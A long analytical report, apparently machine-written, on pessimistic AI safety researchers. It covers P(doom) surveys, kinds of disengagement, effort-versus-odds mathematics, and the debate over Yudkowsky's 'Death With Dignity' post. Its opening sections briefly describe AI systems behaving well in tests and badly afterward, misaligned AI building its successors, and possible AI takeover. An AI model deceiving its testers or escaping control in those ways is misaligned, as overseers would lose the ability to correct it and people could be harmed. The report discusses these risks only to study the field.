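# Disengagement, pursuit of enjoyment and comfortable work among pessimistic AI safety researchers

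## What the patterns are and who is meant

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend (the problem of alignment), work out what is going on inside neural networks, or catch models that misbehave. Political work concerns laws, treaties and the rules that companies set for themselves. People in the field worry about a range of harms, but their distinctive worry is that humans could permanently lose control of AI more capable than they are, and that humanity might not survive.

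In this report, a "pessimist" is someone who has worked on AI safety and believes both that catastrophe is likely and that present efforts are probably inadequate. The term excludes people who think the danger is grave but expect the field to deal with it, as well as people who have never worked on the problem. Some pessimists keep working as before. Others quit or cut back, try to enjoy the years they think are left, choose pleasant problems that don't address the main risk, or make symbolic gestures without a plan.

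### Why some expect catastrophe

Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot look up a system's goals. They test its behavior instead, but a capable enough system might behave well in tests and badly afterward. Companies and countries are also competing, and each hesitates to slow down alone. AI does a growing share of AI research, so progress could outpace safety work. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Signing it does not necessarily indicate pessimism, since the statement opens with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better and asks the US government to back tools for pacing development.

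P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 forum comment, and it became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. People who quote a P(doom) don't always mean the same outcomes or time frame. They can also find their own estimate alarming while thinking catastrophe is far from likely. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

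Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI can transform or end human society. They also differ in what they measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events people may have in mind, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. The gaps between these events matter to a pessimist making plans. Someone deciding whether to keep working should care most about the point of no return, while someone deciding whether to pay into a pension has more reason to ask when ordinary life will stop.

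### How pessimistic the field is

The most useful recent figures come from a February 2026 survey of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. Fifty-nine of them agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

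The organizers also asked respondents by what year they saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs. The median answer was 2033. About 22% of respondents saw at least an even chance by 2030, and 73% by 2035.

So the typical leader in this group thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility, but not the likely result. About a quarter put it at even odds or worse. That quarter is the closest thing in the survey to a count of pessimists, but it is a rough one because the questions covered risk, dates and priorities, not whether present efforts are adequate. The 25% estimate is also not a 25% chance that everyone dies, because it includes "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future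 might not be bad in itself.

Selection is a bigger problem, because people who think the risk is small rarely build a career on it, and fewer still get invited to a summit about it. One critic of the results guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. AI researchers at large are much less worried. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them answered a similar question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard University, whose mean before the event was 50.5%, higher than the safety leaders' mean. The questions were worded somewhat differently, and AI advanced quickly between 2023 and 2026, but the comparison still suggests that the estimates depend heavily on who takes part.

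Answers to open questions show a similar pattern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and most did not name an existential threat. Concern about the speed of development is more common. In a survey described in Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though a person can favor this without thinking that efforts to make AI safe are hopeless.

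The February dates are probably outdated. In the autumn METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months earlier, the team member with the shortest timelines had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The team also thinks companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

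Not everyone moved so far. Mowshowitz puts the 2027 date at somewhat under 50% and notes that many skeptics remain. But some well-known researchers have become very worried. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By November Christiano was discussing a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and using the platform to call for a pause. The safety leaders might give a higher P(doom) today, though in February shorter timelines correlated only weakly with higher risk estimates (−0.25).

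### Four responses, and a fifth that resembles them

Disengagement means leaving AI safety work, or putting much less effort into it, because it seems hopeless. For example, a researcher who has decided that no alignment method will work in time drops to two days a week and stops proposing projects. A researcher who goes part-time to look after a sick parent has not disengaged, because hopelessness is not the reason.

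Hedonic retreat means giving up on changing the outcome and enjoying the time one expects to have left instead. An example is a policy analyst who resigns, cashes in her retirement savings and goes sailing because she doesn't expect to live to sixty. Hedonic retreat often overlaps with disengagement, but someone who loses hope and leaves the field for a dull job in insurance has only disengaged. Enjoyment alone isn't hedonic retreat, since plenty of people with a high P(doom) take good holidays and come back to work.

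Comfortable work is harder to spot because the person stays in the field. It is work chosen because it is pleasant or yields visible progress, even though it does not address the risk that motivates it. For example, an engineer who fears that superhuman systems will deceive their makers might spend three years polishing a test of chatbot politeness because the papers keep getting accepted. Easy progress does not prove that someone is seeking comfort, since tractability (how much progress an extra unit of effort produces) is a good reason to pick one problem over another if the problem bears on the risk.

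Symbolic effort is action that expresses concern or defiance without a plausible way to change the outcome. For example, a researcher might publish an angry letter every year without addressing it to anyone who could act on it. A protest with a small chance of persuading a legislature is not symbolic effort, because it has a plausible way to change the outcome even if it will probably fail.

All four can be mistaken for reasoned reprioritization, which means changing one's work or effort after comparing the expected results of the alternatives. A theorist might compare another two years on her proof with two years at a government testing institute, decide the institute would lower the risk more, and move. Reasoned reprioritization can also mean working less. Someone who has been working eighty hours a week might cut back after judging that fifty would produce better research over the next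 three years.

### Despair and burnout

A colleague who has lost hope can look much like one who is worn out. Philosophers treat despair as an emotion that contains a view of how things will turn out. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, describe a person who thinks that something she badly wants to avoid is very likely or certain to happen, or has already happened. The thought is painful and changes her motivation, so she often stops trying to prevent the event. They also hold that despair is intense by nature, unlike disappointment, which can be mild.

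A high P(doom) is not the same as despair, because a researcher can hold the belief without suffering, or suffer without losing drive. Despair doesn't always lead to inaction either. Menges and Altehenger argue that it can provide a "reflective break" in which people rearrange their values and find new strategies. They are writing about climate change, and mainly about despair over the harm itself rather than an individual's despair at being powerless. The second kind may matter more for AI safety workers. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% can still believe that her work lowers it slightly and that this is worth a career, while someone who puts it at 30% may be convinced that nothing she does will change it.

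Burnout is a different condition. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The definition doesn't mention expectations about the future. An alignment researcher who is confident the problem will be solved can therefore burn out after a year of bad management and weekend deadlines, and a convinced pessimist can enjoy the job without burning out.

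Cynicism about one's job, a symptom of burnout, is easy to mistake for a considered judgment that the job is futile, and the cynical person may make this mistake too. A long rest can serve as a rough test. If a researcher's motivation returns after three months off but their forecast hasn't changed, exhaustion was probably the main cause of their disengagement.

### Why behavior does not settle it

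Two researchers can resign from the same laboratory for different reasons, one because the work feels hopeless and the other because she has found a job where she expects to do more good. Their departures would look identical in the laboratory's records. Their next jobs might not distinguish them either, since the first researcher could join the same government institute as the second for the better hours.

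The same belief can also lead to different acts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that may be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported him but kept his own job, a contrast that Hall also draws in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Coxon is an awkward example of a pessimist, though, because he worked on making models more capable. His exit was a refusal to help build them and took nothing away from safety research.

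Even people whom the press groups together leave for different reasons. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military contracts, and some thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. One departing researcher described a plan in four steps: not wanting to take part, resigning, telling people roughly why, and then having no idea. Whether that is symbolic effort depends on whether telling people could plausibly change anything, which can't be judged from the resignation alone.

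Leaving technical research can even be what the field's leaders recommend. In the February survey, 58 respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%. A programmer who gives up alignment experiments to lobby a parliament may be following that advice, even if it looks like dropping out to old colleagues.

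The remaining questions are how common each of the four responses is among pessimists, and how anyone, including the person concerned, can tell them from reasoned reprioritization. Theory helps with the second question, because the marks of a reasoned change depend on how much effort is worth making when success looks unlikely, and on whether working "for dignity" is a sound aim. First-person accounts give reasons, but only from people who chose to write them down. Reports of how people save, spend and rest often leave out the motive. Judgments of research agendas bear on comfortable work, but they come from critics who have their own agendas. Surveys and career records are the natural place to look for counts of lost hope, burnout and departures. There are also experiments and studies of other people who expect a short future, who are easier to study but may not resemble AI researchers very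 closely.

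## Theory: how much effort is worth making when success looks unlikely

Someone who expects to fail can still have a good reason to try. Whether trying is worthwhile depends on how much her work raises the chance of success, what success is worth to her, and what else she could do with her time. AI safety researchers often think about this using a curve that relates effort to the probability of success.

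### The logistic success curve

Let p be the probability that humanity survives the arrival of very capable AI. The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 1% to odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of those odds. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

This is the logistic curve. It looks like a stretched S, almost flat when p is near zero, steep in the middle and flat again when p is near one. Differentiating it gives e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L))², which simplifies to

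dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at a p of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

Now suppose that a given amount of work always adds the same amount to L, and so always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Adding 0.69 to L doubles the odds, which raises p from 50% to 66.7%, from 1% to 1.98%, or from 0.1% to 0.2%. The same work therefore raises p about one-seventeenth as much for a team that starts at 1% as for one that starts at 50%.

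*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 2017, applies the curve to a failing company. Amber has invested in a firm that builds trading drones, and its boss doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to talk to him, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral replies that tactful advice might multiply the odds of success by five, but only from one in a million to one in 200,000. Coral would rather give up on hopeless projects and put the effort into those with, say, a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise to 47%.

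Coral can walk away because there are other companies to help. A pessimist has only one humanity to save, so triage means choosing among risks, among parts of the AI problem, or between work and the rest of life. The curve supports working less hard in the last of these choices, because lost sleep and missed time with one's children are just as bad whatever p is, while the benefit of extra work shrinks with the slope. Someone who worked every weekend when they put the chance of survival at 50% could reasonably stop doing so when they put it at 1%.

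But growing pessimism can also make effort more valuable, because the curve is symmetric and effort makes little difference when survival is nearly certain. The median safety leader in the February 2026 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, where the slope is 0.19. If that leader's estimate rises to 50%, the slope rises to 0.25 and extra work becomes more valuable. The slope falls below 0.19 only once the estimate passes 75%. A researcher whose P(doom) has gone from 10% to 40% therefore cannot use the curve to justify cutting her hours.

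### Whether effort moves the odds equally everywhere

All of this assumes that a week of work adds as much to L at 1% as it does at 50%. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which compares ways of improving the long-term future, makes this assumption explicit. In its model, the log-odds equal a starting value plus αE, where E is effort and α is how far each unit of effort shifts them. One more unit then raises the probability p by α·p(1 − p). Forethought points out that α varies enormously between problems and can change as work on a single problem proceeds. When p is 1%, work that shifts the log-odds 25 times as far as usual raises p as much as ordinary work does at 50%.

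When the outlook is bad, α could be high or low. If hardly anyone has worked on a problem, the first serious attempts may find easy improvements. But a theory that takes thirty years to build adds nothing if the catastrophe comes in five. Nobody can rerun history to measure α, so equal steps are only a convenient assumption.

Timelines matter here as well as P(doom). A researcher whose timeline drops from fifteen years to two may be right to abandon a long theoretical project for emergency policy work, even if her P(doom) hasn't changed, because the α of the old project is now much lower.

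Which problem a person works on also matters if success requires solving several. Suppose that survival requires solving two independent problems, an easy one that the field has a 90% chance of solving and a hard one that it has a 1% chance of solving. The overall chance is 0.9%. Doubling the odds on the easy problem raises it to 0.95%, while doubling the odds on the hard problem raises it to 1.78%, a gain almost nineteen times as large. This is the simplest argument against comfortable work. Someone who picks the easy problem because it gives quick results has to be far more effective there than on the hard one to improve the chance of survival as much. She might be, and people disagree about which problems are hard.

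### Humanity's stake and one's own

The value of effort depends on the stakes as well as the slope, so a small gain in probability can still be worth a great deal. The short post *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU stands for expected utility) makes this argument and credits it to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it could have an expected value comparable to saving a planetary civilization, though no longer a cosmic one. The post compares worrying about the part of the risk that nobody can change to worrying about sunk costs. Someone whose estimate of survival falls from 50% to 1% has had terrible news, but her decision depends only on what her work can still change.

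Few people could double humanity's odds on their own. Suppose instead that one researcher's whole career improves them by 0.01%. The figure is invented, but it lets us compare the two kinds of stake.

| Chance of survival at the start | Gain in probability from one career | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion | Expected extra life for one person with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | 9 hours |
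| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 2 minutes |

The career is worth having in all three rows for someone who gives every life equal weight, even without counting future generations. Someone who cares only about her own survival wouldn't find it worthwhile in any of them, because nobody works for decades to gain nine hours. She may stay for the salary or because the problems are interesting, but her own survival was never much of a reason, so a fall in p does little to weaken her reasons for staying.

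Another comparison comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in David Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. That risk is a good enough reason to wear a helmet or a seat belt, but a poor reason to choose a profession. They also suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. If a year of a researcher's work costs $250,000, $1 billion pays for 4,000 years of work. Ten years of one person's work then has a 1 in 40 million chance of averting a catastrophe, which equals about 200 expected lives saved. This is well below the middle row of the table, but still a lot for one person to achieve.

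Most people are only partly altruistic, and for them the curve can change whether the career is worth staying in. If a researcher would give one hour of her time to save a stranger's life, the career is worth 200,000 hours of her time when p is 50%, more than twice the 80,000 hours in a working life. At 1% it is worth 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and at 0.1% about five months. A large enough fall in p therefore gives her a good reason to leave, even if her values stay the same.

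### The case for leaving

High stakes don't give someone a reason to work on a problem if the work can't change the outcome. Suppose a researcher believes that companies will build superhuman AI within three years, that no method could align it by then, and that no government will intervene. Her α is zero, so the expected number of lives her work saves is also zero, however many are at risk. The stronger her case that every approach must fail, the weaker her reason to work on any of them. She would do better to move to a problem where her effort could make a difference, or to quit. Someone who believes AI safety work is valuable therefore can't consistently believe that nothing helps, though she can consistently have a high P(doom) if she thinks the work could lower it.

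Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives a different argument, about how much is at stake. He assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. The future is worth less when the risk is high because humanity probably won't last long even if it survives the present century.

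It follows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f·v, whatever the risk was at the start. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, namely half a century of human existence. If people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points, greater pessimism lowers the value of their work, because each point is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%. Thorstad tries several repairs to the model. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, for example, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 495v when the risk is 2%, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

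A pessimist can still justify the effort under one assumption, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Many people who worry about AI could accept some version of it, since they fear one particular transition. If the risk is 95% this century and 0.1% per century afterward, surviving the transition is worth about a thousand centuries, compared with barely more than one if the risk is 95% in every century. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

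Thorstad's argument mostly challenges the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value. The eight billion people in the table are already alive, so the value of saving them doesn't depend on what happens a thousand centuries from now. Thorstad allows that the work may be valuable, and says that a risk reduction of one trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. The one-in-a-million and one-in-ten-million gains in the table are far larger than one trillionth. A pessimist who leaves AI safety for other work, such as global health, also has to discount the value of that work, because a child saved from malaria may live only five more years if the catastrophe comes in five years.

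### Working for the worlds where work matters

The usual answer to extreme pessimism is that nobody should be certain of doom. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, who writes about applied psychology, Rodriguez (2026) distinguishes worlds where AI isn't a serious danger, worlds where humanity was doomed from the start, and worlds where people can make a difference. She can't change the outcome in the first two, so she acts for the third. Greenberg adds that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident.

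Suppose a researcher is 95% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but gives a 5% probability to its being 50%. Her overall estimate of survival is then 2.6%. Work that would double the odds of survival whichever is right raises that estimate by 0.93 percentage points, about nine times as much as if she had been certain of the 0.1% figure. Roughly nine tenths of the gain comes from the case she considers unlikely.

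Uncertainty doesn't always help, though. Forethought illustrates this with a campaigner who gives a city bill even odds of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying could tip the vote. If the mayor has already settled how they will vote and the campaigner just doesn't know which way, lobbying is probably useless. In the model, with α held fixed, the expected effect of a unit of effort is proportional to p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of p, where p̄ is the average estimate. The researcher in the earlier example would gain 2.5 percentage points from doubling the odds if she were sure that the chance of survival was 2.6%. Being torn between two pictures reduces that gain by more than half, though it still leaves her with more than if she were sure of doom. For one long-term goal, a mostly great future for a civilization that survives, Forethought estimates that wide uncertainty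 cuts the expected effect by about 60%, a modest reduction compared with the factors of ten and a hundred elsewhere in the calculation.

Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) answers Thorstad in the same way. If a model on which the future is enormously valuable deserves even 1% credence, the expected stakes are high whatever the other models imply, unless some equally credible model has stakes just as large on the other side. Showing that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false is therefore not enough. Thorstad objects in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that people can name any number of strange futures with enormous stakes, including one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that most of them deserve far less than 1%. The probabilities also multiply, so an argument that relies on three 1% assumptions is down to one in a million.

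Chappell is right about how expected value works, and Thorstad is right that the 1% needs support. The researcher in the example can rely on weaker assumptions than the ones they dispute. She wants to save people who already exist, so her reasoning doesn't depend on the distant future, and her 5% concerns a question on which informed people disagree. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years that different projects took and judges alignment harder than steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo program. It offers a guess that the work is 10% to 20% done, but still doubts that it will be finished in time. One person's guess proves little, but a pessimist would need a strong reason to give views like this no weight at all.

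The researcher can work for the hopeful worlds without believing that she lives in one. She should still use her overall estimate of 2.6% when she makes decisions about her pension. When she chooses a project, she should ask what would help if the chance of survival were 50%, because that is where she has most of her influence. She may then choose a method that would fail if the grim picture were true. Colleagues who are sure of the grim picture might call this comfortable work, but her reason for choosing it is sound.

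### More play at the bottom of the curve

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), posted by Ruby on the forum LessWrong, is about living with the expectation that everyone will probably die within a decade or two. It distinguishes enjoying value now ("harvesting") from preparing for value later ("sowing"). Most of the expected value lies in the future, because the future could be so large, but Ruby would still harvest some value now, for three reasons. People need fun and company to work well. The future may never arrive, in which case whatever they enjoyed is all they get. And someone who never enjoys anything may forget what she is trying to protect.

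Ruby thinks that in theory doom shifts the balance toward the present, especially if nobody can do anything about it, but that in practice the right amount of enjoyment depends mostly on what a particular person needs to flourish. When there is a clear way to make progress and the probability of success is near the middle of the curve, people should play less and work more. At the bottom of the curve, it makes less sense to sacrifice the present.

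Ruby also passes on an idea from Habryka, that people could trade with themselves across possible worlds. They would work harder in worlds where effort counts for more and, in return, spend more time on hobbies in worlds where it counts for less. For example, suppose a researcher thinks she is equally likely to end up in a world where p is 50% and in one where it is 1%. Working 50 hours a week in both gives 50 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.01 = 13 units of expected progress. If she works 60 hours in the first world and 40 in the second, she gets 15.4 units for the same average hours. But nobody enforces the trade, and if she takes the extra leisure in the second world but wouldn't have worked 60 hours in the first, she is only working less.

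Ruby rejects hedonic retreat, arguing that a good person doesn't quit and retire to the countryside, because nobody knows enough to rule out a lucky outcome and the future could be extraordinarily good. Ruby also finds satisfaction in continuing and expects that giving up would feel worse. That is a fair reason for Ruby to continue, but it won't hold for everyone.

Ruby's estimates fit this position fairly well. Ruby wonders in the post whether the chance of things going well is 3% or 5%, and in the comments puts the probability that everyone dies at perhaps 90% to 95%. Chances of survival between 3% and 10% give slopes between 0.03 and 0.09, or roughly a ninth to a third of the maximum. Slopes that low support longer holidays, but they are still much too high to support quitting for anyone who cares about humanity's stake.

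Effort can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with expected value. In a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby doubts that many people can give a plan very low odds and stay motivated to carry it out. Ruby also insists that doom may change people's strategies but doesn't change their values. A researcher who still wants humanity to survive and now thinks a different job would help more has changed her strategy. Comparing results could lead her to make that change, but not to stop caring whether humanity survives.

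### Marks of a reasoned change

If a researcher's decision changed because she compared expected results, some part of that comparison must have changed first. This is the order of events if she reads a new forecast in October, revises her own estimate in November and resigns in January. If she resigns in May and concludes in July that alignment was always hopeless, the conclusion probably served to justify the resignation.

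The evidence should also be independent of her mood. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* warns that predicting doom can cause depression and that depression makes predictions gloomier. It also describes its author's own pull toward certainty, since a definite bad outcome can be easier to live with than an open question, and bad news hurts less when there is no hope. An estimate that fell from 20% to 2% over a miserable winter with no relevant news is weak grounds for a career change.

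Someone who leaves alignment research should be able to name the options she turned down, including other jobs within AI safety, and say roughly why she expected less from them. Rest and time with family can be among the options she compares. If she says openly that she now gives more weight to her children and less to humanity's small remaining chance, she has made a reasoned choice, though others may dislike it.

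A researcher's change in effort should match the size of the update. If her estimate of the chance of survival drops from 30% to 20%, the slope falls from 0.21 to 0.16, or by about a quarter. That fits cutting her work week from 50 hours to 40, but not quitting. A drop from 30% to 1% cuts the slope by 95%, which could justify almost any reduction in effort. The match will often be rough, because a laboratory may not offer part-time posts and someone who was already close to leaving needs only a small update to quit.

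Finally, contrary evidence should be able to reverse the decision. Coral, in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, defends written business plans on similar grounds. The plans are nearly always wrong, but people who write them can see which belief has failed and when to change course. A researcher who leaves because she expects no international agreement on AI could write down that she would return if two major powers accepted inspections of their data centers. If they do and she stays away, she should re-examine her original explanation, though she may have a good new reason, such as a job where she now does more good.

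Outsiders can check the order of events most easily, because blog posts, public forecasts and resignation letters are dated, although people often change their minds months before they announce it. Outsiders can rarely check how a researcher compared her alternatives unless she wrote the comparison down or discussed it with colleagues, and her next job is only a hint. To judge whether her change in effort fits her change in P(doom), they need measures of both from before and after. Her manager may know her hours, but few people publish their estimates regularly. Outsiders can't see whether she would increase her effort again after good news until there is some, which may take a long time.

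The checks are better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one. If a researcher resigned before the evidence appeared, that counts heavily against the claim that she resigned because of it. But someone who had already decided to leave could write a memo with the right dates to justify it. A missing memo means little, because most people change jobs without writing one. The researcher knows more than anyone else about her hours, moods and alternatives, but she also has the most to gain from a flattering account. She can guard against this a little by writing down her estimate, her options and what would change her mind before she decides, and giving a dated copy to a friend who disagrees with her.

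## Theory: the dispute over working for dignity

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he worked. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. He said MIRI had failed, and he expected the other leading research programs to fail too. If the more careful companies held back, he thought a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Since he considered survival out of reach, he proposed helping humanity "die with slightly more dignity."

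He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, so anything that doubles the odds earns one dignity point, however low they were. This means people can hope to earn a point even if they have no hope of saving the world.

Because of the date, many readers wondered whether he meant it. The post ends with a Q&A, and in the last answer Yudkowsky assures a worried reader that it is all an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI later commented that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, both endorsed the comment. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them shared his gloom. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them had estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

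*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement for LessWrong readers, describes the trap Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid. Someone who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it will often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. She may lie in bed depressed, or spend a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. There are three ways out. She could change her psychology so that long odds stop discouraging her, but people rarely manage this. She could persuade herself that some plan will probably work. Or she could change her goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, as Yudkowsky suggests. He thinks this does less harm than false hope, because someone who talks herself into one unlikely belief will also start making bad predictions about everything connected with it.

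### What earns a point

By this definition, an act with no chance of working earns no dignity. If a researcher chains himself to the door of an AI company on a holiday weekend and nobody changes their plans, humanity's odds stay the same, however brave he was. The proposal therefore opposes symbolic effort, and Yudkowsky's answers to imagined questions fit this reading. He tells people not to run through the streets wailing about doom, because that would make everyone who believes in the danger look foolish and hurt their chances if an unexpected hope appeared. He also rejects calm acceptance of death, since it doesn't improve the odds, and says fighting a little longer earns a little more dignity, though he was trying less hard himself by then. He dismisses comfortable work too, asking whether MIRI should have picked "easy irrelevant fake problems" that give an illusion of progress.

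A failed attempt can still earn points. Suppose a team builds a lie detector for AI systems that has a 1 in 500 chance of giving a usable warning in time, but it gives none. The team still improved the odds, because nobody could have known the result beforehand. But some of Yudkowsky's examples make it harder to distinguish an attempt that is unlikely to succeed from a gesture. He calls it more dignified if people make a heroic effort to build a warning system that could not have worked, because the company had since changed the format of its networks. He also writes about what would look better on humanity's tombstone, which could lead a reader who forgets the log-odds to conclude that the aim is to be seen trying.

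Other readers took the post as resignation. One of the best-known replies called the goal "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level, and its author doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. João (2025), in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values*, summarized the post by saying that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat." But two people who commented on the original said it had convinced them to work on alignment themselves, because they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. These few comments can't show which reaction was more common, but they do show that people reacted to the same words in opposite ways, so a researcher who says she is "dying with dignity" might be working harder than ever or barely working.

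Treating dignity points as the final goal can also lead someone to choose a policy with a lower chance of survival. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while another gives either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a coin toss. The second policy gives a better chance overall, 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone who maximizes expected dignity points would choose the first. For the same reason, she might avoid learning important facts, since news that could be very good or very bad lowers her expected score. Defenders of the idea replied that survival is still the final goal, and that dignity points are a way to measure progress when the chance of survival is low. They said people should aim for gains in log-odds in the short run and for survival itself in the long run, much as a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only a fraction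 of her money on each one.

Log odds are good for keeping score because people with very different forecasts can agree on how much they have changed. One commenter imagined a breakthrough that cuts his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Each change is worth about one point, although the first looks much larger. Another commenter compared the two camps to survivors of a plane crash who know that the shore lies to the west and can agree on how far they have swum, even though they disagree about how far away it is.

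### Betting everything on one plan

One of the imagined questioners in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world. There are strong arguments that it won't work, but if they are right, everyone dies anyway, so he asks whether he should act as if they are wrong. Yudkowsky says he shouldn't, because in his experience people who make one convenient assumption go on to assume away each new unpleasant fact, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of existing.

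Yudkowsky also thinks that plans in an unfamiliar and hostile field nearly always look better than they are. He would give a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance no chance at all. Such schemes can also do harm, because they take people and money from work that doesn't depend on the assumption, and their inventors have already found a reason to ignore objections. If humanity survives, he expects that his picture of the problem will have been wrong in a way nobody predicted, and that people who had stayed realistic will have been ready to use the opportunity.

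His warning about stacked assumptions is convincing, but his rule about the 40% plan goes too far, since engineers have often completed projects that looked uncertain at the start.

The argument still allows a researcher to work for the worlds where work matters, as long as she relies on a single assumption, gives it a probability and keeps her overall estimate in view. Yudkowsky grants that a person could bet on an improbable assumption once, if expected utility could justify such a bet at all. The inventor of the scheme gives his assumption no probability and makes it only because he thinks he would be doomed otherwise.

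### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal of improving humanity's log-odds but rejects the slogan, noting that the first results of his online search for the phrase were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He prefers "playing to your outs", an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage each turn. She should instead work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play so that she can win if she draws one. For AI safety, that could mean looking for new alignment methods, finding exceptional researchers, or working on policies that buy time.

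Ladish thinks he and Yudkowsky have the same strategy and differ only in mood. The mood matters to him because he worries that too few people try to come up with good plans. He had recently talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

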